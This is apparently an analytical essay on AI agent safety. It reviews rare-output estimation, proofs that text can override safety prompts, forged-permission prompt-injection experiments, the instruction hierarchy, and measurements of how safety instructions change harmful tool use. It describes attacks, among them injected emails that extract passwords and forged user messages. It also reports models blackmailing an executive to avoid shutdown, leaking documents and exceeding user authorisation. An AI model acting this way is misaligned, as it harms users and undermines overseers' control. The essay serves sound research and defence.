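Developers who want to establish a probability of 10⁻⁸ usually use importance sampling, because waiting for the event to occur by chance would take too many samples. They draw samples from an altered distribution where the event is common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and an altered model produces it one time in ten. It then appears about 100 times in 1,000 samples. Each appearance is weighted by 0.00001, the ratio of the original probability to the altered one, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

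In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating such probabilities on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model using greedy decoding would output a particular token when given random inputs. For comparison, they first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each method about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

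Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second approach, which extrapolated from the model's internal activity without finding an input that produced the token, did worse but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the set-up was artificial, because the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out.

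Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same kind of small model. They found that for the rarest tokens, a search over inputs often finds no example and gives an estimate of exactly zero, which a reader could easily mistake for proof that the event is impossible. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, just as six stages with a one in ten chance each give a total chance of one in a million. It often had the smallest errors when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. But when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to guess too high could do better. Guessing too high is usually the safer mistake for somebody deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database.

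Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often ordinary chat models give harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more compliant, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

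Yang and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities by altering the model's weights. They tested their method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, that they could check independently. For events below 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate gave an average error of 1.2 orders of magnitude at the 95th percentile, so roughly one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of 16. That is impressive for so few samples, but many of the events were simple, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

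Any importance sampling estimate will usually leave out a way the harm can happen if the altered model hardly ever produces it. For a case like PocketOS, an altered agent that often writes database commands but never calls the hosting company's interface would give an estimate that is too low. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't alter the model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem headed for the rare event and drop some of the others, adjusting their weights so that the total weight stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average, whichever signal selects the answers to copy. But plain sampling is also right on average, and it nearly always returns zero for a very rare event, so the method still needs a good signal.

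### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

All these methods estimate a probability for one context or one known distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues asked what a few hundred test prompts can show about the worst prompt among tens of thousands. They measured the probability of the bad output for each test prompt, even when it was tiny, and then looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of prompts.

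Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, two thirds of its earlier size. If every tenfold increase has the same effect, the exponent is about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000, which gives the worst prompt a probability of about 0.2% and 1.7% respectively. Jones and colleagues fit such a curve to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

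When the method used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of its forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

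In most of these experiments, the bad output was one specific sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in actual use, and Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. Every tool result changes an agent's context, so the assumption about the distribution is harder to satisfy for an agent than for a chatbot.

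Rare outputs are hard to train away for the same reason that they are hard to measure. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce it during training. They demonstrated this with a small model that wrote two tokens after a fixed prompt, so they could calculate the exact total probability of swear words and similar words. Standard methods reduced it quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that deliberately searched for bad outputs pushed it much lower. A developer therefore can't assume that more standard training will keep reducing a small probability tenfold.

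### When "practically zero" is a fair claim

Whether a probability is small enough to treat as zero depends on how many outputs the agent produces and how much harm a failure would do, so a claim of "practically zero" should state both. One data deletion in 10,000 tasks may be acceptable to a firm that can restore its data in ten minutes, but that rate would be reckless for a firm without backups.

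The probability should come from the upper end of the measurement's uncertainty range. If an estimate of 10⁻⁸ could easily be too low by a factor of 16, it supports a claim of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. An estimate of zero supports only an upper bound set by the number of samples. The judge's error rate has to be lower than the probability in question, unless somebody checks its verdicts. The result applies only to the model, instructions, tools and sampling settings tested. For instance, finding no harmful outputs under greedy decoding or truncation doesn't show that plain sampling won't produce them.

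Whether a very small probability can be treated as zero depends mostly on the contexts the agent will face. For ordinary errors, the developer can use an average over realistic contexts, provided that the tests include enough different situations and not just many runs of a few. That average is the wrong measure if outsiders can write text that the agent will read, because an attacker doesn't pick contexts at random. The developer then needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful output in the worst context an attacker could find, and neither a clean test record nor any of these estimates provides one.

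It is practically impossible for an agent to output a chapter of *Moby-Dick* spelled backwards unless someone asks for it. It is safe to assume that nobody will ask this of an agent tidying test records, so no test is necessary. A harmful deletion is harder to rule out because it is close to what the agent is supposed to do. If the agent makes 40 decisions a day, showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 4.4 million independent test decisions without a harmful deletion. A developer could run that many on simulated databases, but would still have to show that these go wrong in the same ways as real ones.

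## Whether later text can override a safety instruction

An agent receives emails, web pages and error messages in the same stream of text as its safety instructions. Any text that comes after an instruction can therefore affect whether the agent follows it, and anyone who can get text in front of the agent can look for wording that overrides the instruction.

Evertz and colleagues gave an agent access to an email account and to files in cloud storage, with a system prompt that told it to keep passwords secret. The user asked for a summary of the latest email, in which an attacker had requested a file containing a password. In 200 runs, split evenly between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, the agent sent the attacker the password 198 times. The two failures came from botched tool calls, so there is no sign that the secrecy instruction stopped any attempt.

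Still, one attack that works on two models from 2024 does not show that some text can override any safety instruction on any model. That claim needs a proof, and several researchers have offered one.

### Text as evidence about who is writing

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from all the text a model might write without a prompt and split its distribution in two:

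P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₊ is a well-behaved component and P₋ an ill-behaved one. It helps to picture them as different kinds of author in the training data, say careful and reckless database administrators. The theorem depends on three numbers:

- α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything.
- γ is a limit on how good P₋ can be. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The average score of P₋ must stay at or below γ, which is negative.
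- β measures how easily one can tell the components apart. If P₋ writes a text, each sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is more than β on average.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Somebody who reads a few lines of an anonymous text can revise their guess about who wrote it, and a mixture does the same arithmetic when it continues a text *s*:

weight of P₋ / weight of P₊ = α / (1 − α) × P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)

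Suppose log 1/α and β are both 20. P₋ then begins with a weight of about two in a billion, and each sentence in its style multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A 20-word sentence has this effect if each word is about 2.7 times as likely under P₋ as under the other component. After one sentence, the two components have roughly equal weight. After two, P₋ outweighs the other by hundreds of millions to one, and the model continues the text much as P₋ alone would.

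Theorem 1 turns this into a length. There is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score to within ε of γ. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.2 sentences.

The logarithm matters most here because even if training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the prompt length given by the formula would grow by only a third of a sentence. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would have the same effect, since Wolf and colleagues prove that this adds log 1,000 inside the brackets.

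Greedy decoding and truncation can remove rare outputs, but they don't help much here because the bad output is no longer rare after the added text.

### How much a safety prompt adds

Theorem 2 covers the case where the developer's safety prompt comes first. Each sentence of that prompt is evidence for P₊ that later text has to outweigh. If each safety sentence shifts the logarithm of the odds by at most 30 and each hostile sentence shifts it back by at least 20, overriding the prompt takes about 1.5 hostile sentences per safety sentence. The formula adds one more sentence and an allowance for chance, which grows with the square root of the safety prompt's length.

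Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities from Llama models. The middle column below uses β = 20, log 1/α = 20 and the ratios they measured for one behaviour (1.5 for the main term and 0.35 for the chance term). For the right-hand column, I chose the ends of their reported ranges that make the required text longest (β = 5, log 1/α = 30, and ratios of 3 and 1). Both columns use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

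| Sentences in the safety prompt | Sentences that suffice to override it | The same, with the least favourable values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 21 | 48 |
| 20 | 37 | 82 |

Even 82 sentences is only a few pages, and an agent may read that much in a single document.

If its assumptions hold, the formula gives a length at which an overriding text certainly exists. A much shorter one may exist too, so ten sentences of rules don't necessarily protect against overriding texts shorter than twenty sentences. In the experiment, the safety prompt gave very little protection.

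For that experiment, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the chat model Llama 2 13B to show the negative side of the personality trait agreeableness. This copy stood in for P₋. They fed the original model longer and longer stretches of the copy's text and measured how the original behaved. A line fitted to the results put the change in behaviour at about three sentences, and the observed change came at a similar length. With a default safety prompt, it came about one sentence later.

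The original model never behaved exactly like the bad one. It gave some disagreeable answers, but in others it still tried to avoid the behaviour. Making disagreeable statements is also very different from deleting a database, which requires an agent to produce a correctly formed tool call.

In a conversation, the model's own replies make an attack harder. A refusal becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write enough to outweigh the replies as well. An agent's log can have the same effect, but it can also accumulate evidence against P₊ if the agent has already acted recklessly once or twice.

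### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires P₋ to stay bad under every possible prompt, which is a strong condition. Reckless administrators might still ask for confirmation if someone has just told them to, and a component built from their writing would then fail the condition. The theorem therefore assumes that a safety instruction can't make P₋ behave better. The instruction can only shift weight away from P₋, and later text can shift it back. If real models respond to instructions even when they are behaving badly, the theorem doesn't apply to them. A developer could make it apply by choosing a γ just below zero, but it would then guarantee only slightly bad behaviour on average.

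A positive probability of harm isn't enough to meet Theorem 1's assumptions, although the paper's abstract reads as if it were. Suppose a faulty agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting a table at each step, whatever it has read. Deletion has a positive probability in every context, yet no prompt can make it more likely. This agent doesn't fit the mixture the theorem assumes, because the probability of *n* deletions in a row is 10⁻⁹ⁿ, which falls too fast for any component with a fixed weight to delete steadily. So the positive probabilities from the softmax argument, even combined with Theorem 1, don't show that every model has a prompt for every harm.

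The argument is also weak in treating a user's hostile text as evidence for P₋. Text in the style of P₋ shifts the weights only if P₊ was unlikely to produce it. But a chat model's training data include many rude and manipulative users who get proper answers, so a well-behaved component could predict a hostile message quite accurately and still answer it well. The message would then be little evidence of which component is at work. That would make β small for text in the user's turn, and the required prompt long or nonexistent.

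There are some smaller gaps too:

- Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so the estimates of α and β come from fine-tuned stand-ins, and Wolf and colleagues call them approximations.
- The guarantee covers only the next sentence, although they suggest one could restate it for paragraphs.
- Theorem 2 concerns safety prompts drawn at random from P₊ and holds for about nine in ten of them at δ = 0.1. A carefully tested instruction isn't a random draw and might do better.
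- A real context is finite. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but an agent that has to read contracts or logs can't live with a limit of a few sentences.

I find the experiment the most persuasive part of the paper because it didn't need the true component P₋. An attacker doesn't have P₋ either, but the stand-in was good enough to make the model misbehave within a few sentences. This makes the mechanism plausible for models like Llama 2, but it doesn't establish that every safety instruction has a short text that defeats it.

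### Later impossibility proofs

Later papers replace the mixture with other assumptions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. They require that an agent's decisions about refusing, using tools and writing to memory depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. For example, translating a request or appending meaningless characters shouldn't change the decision.

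They first show that a model can't reliably tell from a token alone who wrote it. Depending on the tokenizer, between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also turned up in ordinary user messages. If TV is the total variation distance between the model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text (1 if they never overlap, 0 if they are identical), the best possible classifier is wrong in a share

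½ · (1 − TV)

of cases, when both kinds are equally common. At a distance of 0.98, that is 1%. Next, they point out that training covers finitely many encodings of a request, while the number of possible encodings has no limit. Correct behaviour on the trained ones therefore can't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The argument so far supports the claim that training gives no guarantee. It doesn't show that an attack always exists, so Pant and colleagues' conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible doesn't follow. A model might behave correctly on all the encodings that nobody tried, even if its developer couldn't prove it from the training record. In their own small test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injection attempts, although the wording and length of the answers changed. The proof also leaves out designs that isolate untrusted text from the model's decisions.

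*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) relies on the fact that if two very smooth functions agree on a small region, they must agree on the whole connected region around it. A model of this kind therefore can't exactly meet one requirement on a region of harmful inputs and a different requirement on a region of harmless ones. The proof depends on the requirements being met exactly, so it doesn't rule out a model that refuses closely enough to the ideal, which would satisfy developers.

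Several proofs concern filters that check or rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Such a filter must also leave some prompt on the border between safe and unsafe unchanged, so it can't make every output safe. The proof assumes a space of prompts without gaps, whereas real text comes in whole tokens. The paper points out that a continuous function can be drawn through any finite set of observations. However, the border point may then lie between real prompts and correspond to no actual text.

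*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient filter can tell certain adversarial prompts from innocent ones. Some of its theorems construct a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, which would be an unusual model for a developer to deploy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) shows that if one adversarial prompt exists, infinitely many do, because an attacker can pad it with harmless text that the model will ignore. A blocklist of known attacks is therefore never complete, but the proof assumes that a first attack exists.

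### When a false claim looks like permission

Unlike in the arguments above, an attacker's text often doesn't need to override the instruction or evade a filter. Replit's agent had standing instructions not to proceed without human approval. Such a rule permits the action once a human approves it, so text that convinces the agent it has approval leads it to take the forbidden action without contradicting the rule.

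*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on cases where the text alone doesn't show whether a request is legitimate. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The email looks the same whether the approval is real or fraudulent, so a fixed rule to ignore such claims would block legitimate refunds, while a fixed rule to accept them would let through anyone who falsely claims approval.

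The paper argues informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An appendix proves a narrower theorem about two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information, one where the action is appropriate and one where an attacker has faked the circumstances. The agent must act with the same probability *p* in both, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

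The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it isn't specific to language models. A human clerk with the same email and no telephone faces the same choice. The mathematics also doesn't show that a prohibition must fail. An agent that reliably refused every refund would have *p* = 0 and would never pay a fraudster, but it would never pay a legitimate customer either. Many firms would accept an agent that refused every request to delete a production database, including legitimate ones.

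Verification can remove the dilemma. If the agent can tell the two situations apart by checking a cryptographic signature, looking up the approval in the firm's records or asking the user, the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't prove that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each check covers only some of the claims an attacker might invent.

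### Tests with forged and ambiguous permission

To see how well current systems handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which was either a claim that the user's assistant already had permission to reply or just an invitation to reply. The user either allowed the assistant to send emails or asked only for something like a summary.

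Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection could barely distinguish the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The test was a little unfair because the classifiers received only the email and not what the user had allowed, but developers often use them this way.

The researchers then compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version Meta trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, neither model should have sent any emails.

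| What the user allowed | Email | Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply | SecAlign 70B sent a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reading only | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Sending | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Sending | Claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim made a difference of only about three or four percentage points. Both models failed mostly by overlooking the limits of the user's request, so we can learn less about deception from this test than one might expect. SecAlign surprisingly scored worse, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have targeted the typical wording of injections, or assumed simpler situations in which no outside action is ever needed. On 4,300 cruder injections written by people, neither model sent anything. But when asked to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of these injections and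 SecAlign only 54.6%.

The attack succeeded far more often when the attacker could revise its emails after each failure. The researchers had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model, and revise them until the assistant sent an email that the user hadn't authorised. With up to 45 attempts at each of 150 scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of them. The original emails had succeeded in one (0.67%).

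The extra attempts explain only part of the gap, because 61.4% of the attacks worked with the first email. Most successful emails contained a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant mistook for the user's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged against other models, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

The set-up somewhat favoured the attacker. The system prompt, which the attacker could read, told the assistant to send emails when appropriate without asking the user first. An assistant that had to ask would have caught many of the forgeries. The unauthorised action was also usually a harmless confirmation. Even so, the 0.67% rate on the original emails was no guide to the rate against an attacker who adapts.

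Explicit instructions worked better in another of their tests, where no one was trying to deceive the agent. A colleague's email thread combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outside contact that they hadn't. Without a stated limit, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Sending no messages in 100 scenarios only shows that the rate is probably below 3%, but the effect is still large for one added sentence.

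### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can reply that a model should weigh text by its source. If training teaches the model that a system prompt outranks an email, it should reject a hostile email's instructions, however persuasive they are. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, traces this idea to Wallace and colleagues, who proposed the "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. OpenAI's current version ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with all higher-ranked ones.

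According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning on artificial conflicts between instructions made models better at keeping to the ranking. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues generated such conflicts from a standard test of instruction following. Guo and colleagues object that the attack texts in that data were fixed and that training on it could make a model refuse too often.

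Their own method uses simple tasks, such as not revealing a PIN or avoiding a certain word, so that a short program can check whether the model obeyed. During training, a second model keeps writing new messages meant to make the first one break its higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks penalize unnecessary refusals, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing whenever a message contains the word "password".

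OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini improved on most measures after this training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which adaptive human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |

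With a written safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training modestly reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat, from 71% to 66%.

The perfect score on prompt injection looks less impressive next to the last row. The injection test uses a fixed set of attacks, while the human attackers could revise theirs after every failure. The 127 attackers competed for bounties that were usually worth $510. They succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts against the trained model, but they made 52 attempts per task on average and broke 11.7% of the tasks. When a second copy of the model checked the answers, the share of broken tasks fell to 7.1%. The tasks involved PINs and forbidden words, so these percentages don't carry over directly to agents that can delete things.

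Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack the improved one, and the attacker's success rate kept rising during training. The output check slowed the rise, which suggests to them that layered defences can help against some adaptive attackers, even if such checks may do little against fixed attacks. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text helped the original GPT-5-Mini. Once the model had learned the ranking, most such additions brought little gain and a larger loss of capability, and some made it less robust.

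Even the best of these results doesn't show how an agent would behave with live tools. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, a 2025 test that does include tool outputs, supplies ready-made tool calls instead of letting the model choose its own in a changing environment.

Documents can also distract an agent when there is no attacker. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, gave models texts to translate, edit or summarise that contained leftovers such as editors' comments and formatting notes. A model passed only if it did the task and ignored all three planted notes. Among the Qwen3 models without a reasoning step, the smallest passed 66% of the time, while the largest passed 38% of the time despite having nearly 400 times as many parameters. Reasoning helped some of the large models and hurt the smaller ones. Further training improved robustness by up to 15.5%.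 None of the leading commercial models was fully robust.

A larger model may be better at spotting text that looks like a request, which helps it respond to users but causes trouble when the text is part of a document. That would explain why this problem doesn't go away as models improve, though the result could have other explanations.

Ranking by source doesn't solve the problem of the forged approval, either. If a developer told the agent that only the user's own messages count as permission, and the agent followed the ranking perfectly, it would ignore a forged approval quoted in an email, but it would also ignore a genuine one forwarded by a colleague. To accept the genuine approval and reject the forged one, the agent needs some way to check who wrote each.

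## How much safety instructions reduce harmful behaviour in tests and in use

Researchers measure the effect of a safety instruction by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it and counting the harmful actions. Several groups did this in 2026. In one comparison, adding a single sentence reduced the share of runs in which an older OpenAI model used blackmail from 91% to 9%. In another, a set of safety instructions changed the scores of three leading models by less than half a point. Much of this difference arises because the researchers counted different things.

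### Forbidden tool calls under three system prompts

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models as assistants in settings such as a drug trial, a school and a law firm. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools, and a user tried to get protected data out of it, usually with a familiar jailbreak such as an invented emergency. A program checked every tool call against fixed rules, so counting forbidden calls didn't depend on another model's judgement.

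The system prompts differed only in their last few lines. The neutral version added nothing. The safety version added instructions for the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. The tool-encouraging version added instructions to call tools proactively and to use all of them. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted at least one forbidden call. Each figure is based on roughly 750 runs.

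| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

The safety lines reduced forbidden calls for every model. They divided the odds of a forbidden call (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about six for GPT-5.2, by about five for Claude, and by between two and five for the other models. Odds are a fairer comparison than percentage points, which show a far larger effect for GPT-5.2 than for Claude partly because Claude had less room to improve.

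The earlier "ask" or "delete" example assumed an instruction that divides the odds by 22,000. The measured effect is very far from that, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the example concerned one token and these runs are whole conversations with a hostile user.

Most of the improvement came from models calling no tools in more of their runs. GPT-5.2 called no tools in 22% of its runs with the neutral prompt and in 67% with the safety prompt. Among the runs in which it did call a tool, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%. For Kimi K2.5, that share fell from 14% to 13%.

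Making no tool calls can be the right response to someone who wants patient records, so this is a real gain. The comparison among runs with tool calls also slightly understates the benefit of the safety lines, since they probably turned the easiest cases into refusals and left the harder ones in the comparison. But there is little sign that the models got better at telling permitted calls from forbidden ones. The study also doesn't show how much legitimate work the safety lines prevented. It included some ordinary requests but counted only forbidden calls in them, so an assistant that refused those requests would have passed.

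A refusal in the final answer did not reliably mean that the model had avoided forbidden tool calls. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs, but in 211 of them it had already made a forbidden call. With the safety prompt, the six models together still made a forbidden call and then refused in 219 runs, about 5% of the total.

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, because a model may fetch the records, recognise what they are, and then decline to include them in its final answer. With the safety prompt, the share of runs in which protected data reached the user fell for every model, including from 46% to 19% for GPT-5.2 and from 11% to 1% for Claude.

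Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that safety training has shaped what models write to users more than it has shaped their tool calls. But their table shows that a few lines of text reduced forbidden tool calls in all six models, which limits how far the hypothesis can be taken.

The set-up probably makes the absolute rates worse than they would be in practice. The simulated tools returned all their data whatever the model asked for, and in four of the six settings any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the absolute rates.

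### Blackmail with and without a safety sentence

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model running a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many models blackmailed him. Adding explicit prohibitions to the system prompt reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

*From 8B to Frontier*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, extends the test to 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. In the safety condition, the system prompt also told the model not to jeopardise human safety. These are some of the blackmail rates:

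| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The sentence reduced GPT-4.1's odds of blackmail by a factor of about 100 but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek Chat's in 100 runs. A developer who had tested it on only one of these models would have learned almost nothing about its effect on the other.

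The effect also varied with the kind of harm. The same addition cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of blackmail from 99% to 64% and its rate of leaking confidential documents from 54% to 12%. In a third scenario, where the model could leave the executive to die by cancelling an emergency call, the rate fell from 91% to between 10% and 13%. One possible reason is that cancelling an emergency call plainly jeopardises human safety, while blackmail fits that phrase only loosely, though this wouldn't explain the result for leaking.

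The zero blackmail rates for the newest Claude and GPT models can't be due to the safety sentence, since these models didn't blackmail anyone without it. They also didn't blackmail anyone when the prompt included a statement that any strategy was acceptable or that no human would review their actions. Each zero comes from 100 runs, so the true rate could be up to about 3%.

There are reasons to be cautious about those zeros. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, identified the scenario as a test in its answers, and a reader of the post suggested that this explains the low rates. Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowers its score on that test, but the improvement may not carry over to different situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge progress on the original blackmail tests but describe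 other failures by recent models in new simulations.

### Safety instructions on everyday tasks

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result for instructions. They built 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. About two thirds were ordinary tasks, and the rest included a problem such as an error message, missing data or a prompt injection. An agent's score is the percentage of scenarios in which both its answer and its sequence of tool calls were correct.

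The researchers then compared two ways of improving an agent. One added safety instructions to its system prompt. The other added "guardrails" that checked each proposed tool call before the software carried it out.

| Model | Change with safety instructions | Change with guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

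With 580 scenarios, a change of 0.3 points is about two scenarios, so the first three results for instructions are indistinguishable from no effect. DeepSeek's gain is about 32 scenarios. Naik and colleagues think capable models have already learned what the instructions contain, and that further prompting can add noise. DeepSeek often chose the wrong tool, and they think explicit guidance on using tools addressed that weakness directly.

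That is plausible, but the score doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. Between 46% and 57% of the failures by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 Pro came from leaving out a required tool call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar entry. A general instruction to be safe does little to prevent such omissions. If an instruction prevented some harmful actions but caused as many needless refusals, the score would stay the same.

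This helps explain why GPT-5.2 improved so much in Cartagena and Teixeira's test while GPT-5.2 Pro did not improve here. The safety prompt in their test warned against exactly the behaviour they counted, and in most runs a user was trying to cause it.

The guardrails also had some advantages over the instructions. They looked for invalid arguments, missing calls and redundant calls, which are the very mistakes that lower the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the checking, and the same model had written the scenarios and graded the results, so guardrail and grader may have shared the same opinions about what counts as correct. (Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the study, although the guardrails ran on a different one.)

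When a guardrail flagged a call, the agent got an explanation and up to two more tries before the software blocked the call and alerted a person. For Claude Opus 4.5 on one platform, this fixed 30 of 151 failures and turned 2 of 429 successes into failures. Because a model decides which calls to flag, these guardrails can miss calls they should catch, unlike a fixed limit in software.

### When nobody states the boundary

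Users often give an agent a job without listing what it mustn't do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and develops them into 286 test tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts the user's private code on the forum from the user's account.

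The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort on the same harness. Overall, the rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

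These figures measure whether agents went beyond what they were asked to do, which isn't always harmful. For example, if an agent archives a few unimportant emails when the user only asked for suggestions, the user loses only some control. More than a third of the violations happened in tasks where overstepping did no direct harm to anyone's safety, privacy or property.

By design, nothing the agent could read named the forbidden action or warned against it. The 19.2% figure therefore reflects how agents behave when they have to work out the limits themselves, not whether an explicit prohibition would have worked. A prohibition may well have helped, since one sentence about needing approval greatly reduced unauthorised messages in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test.

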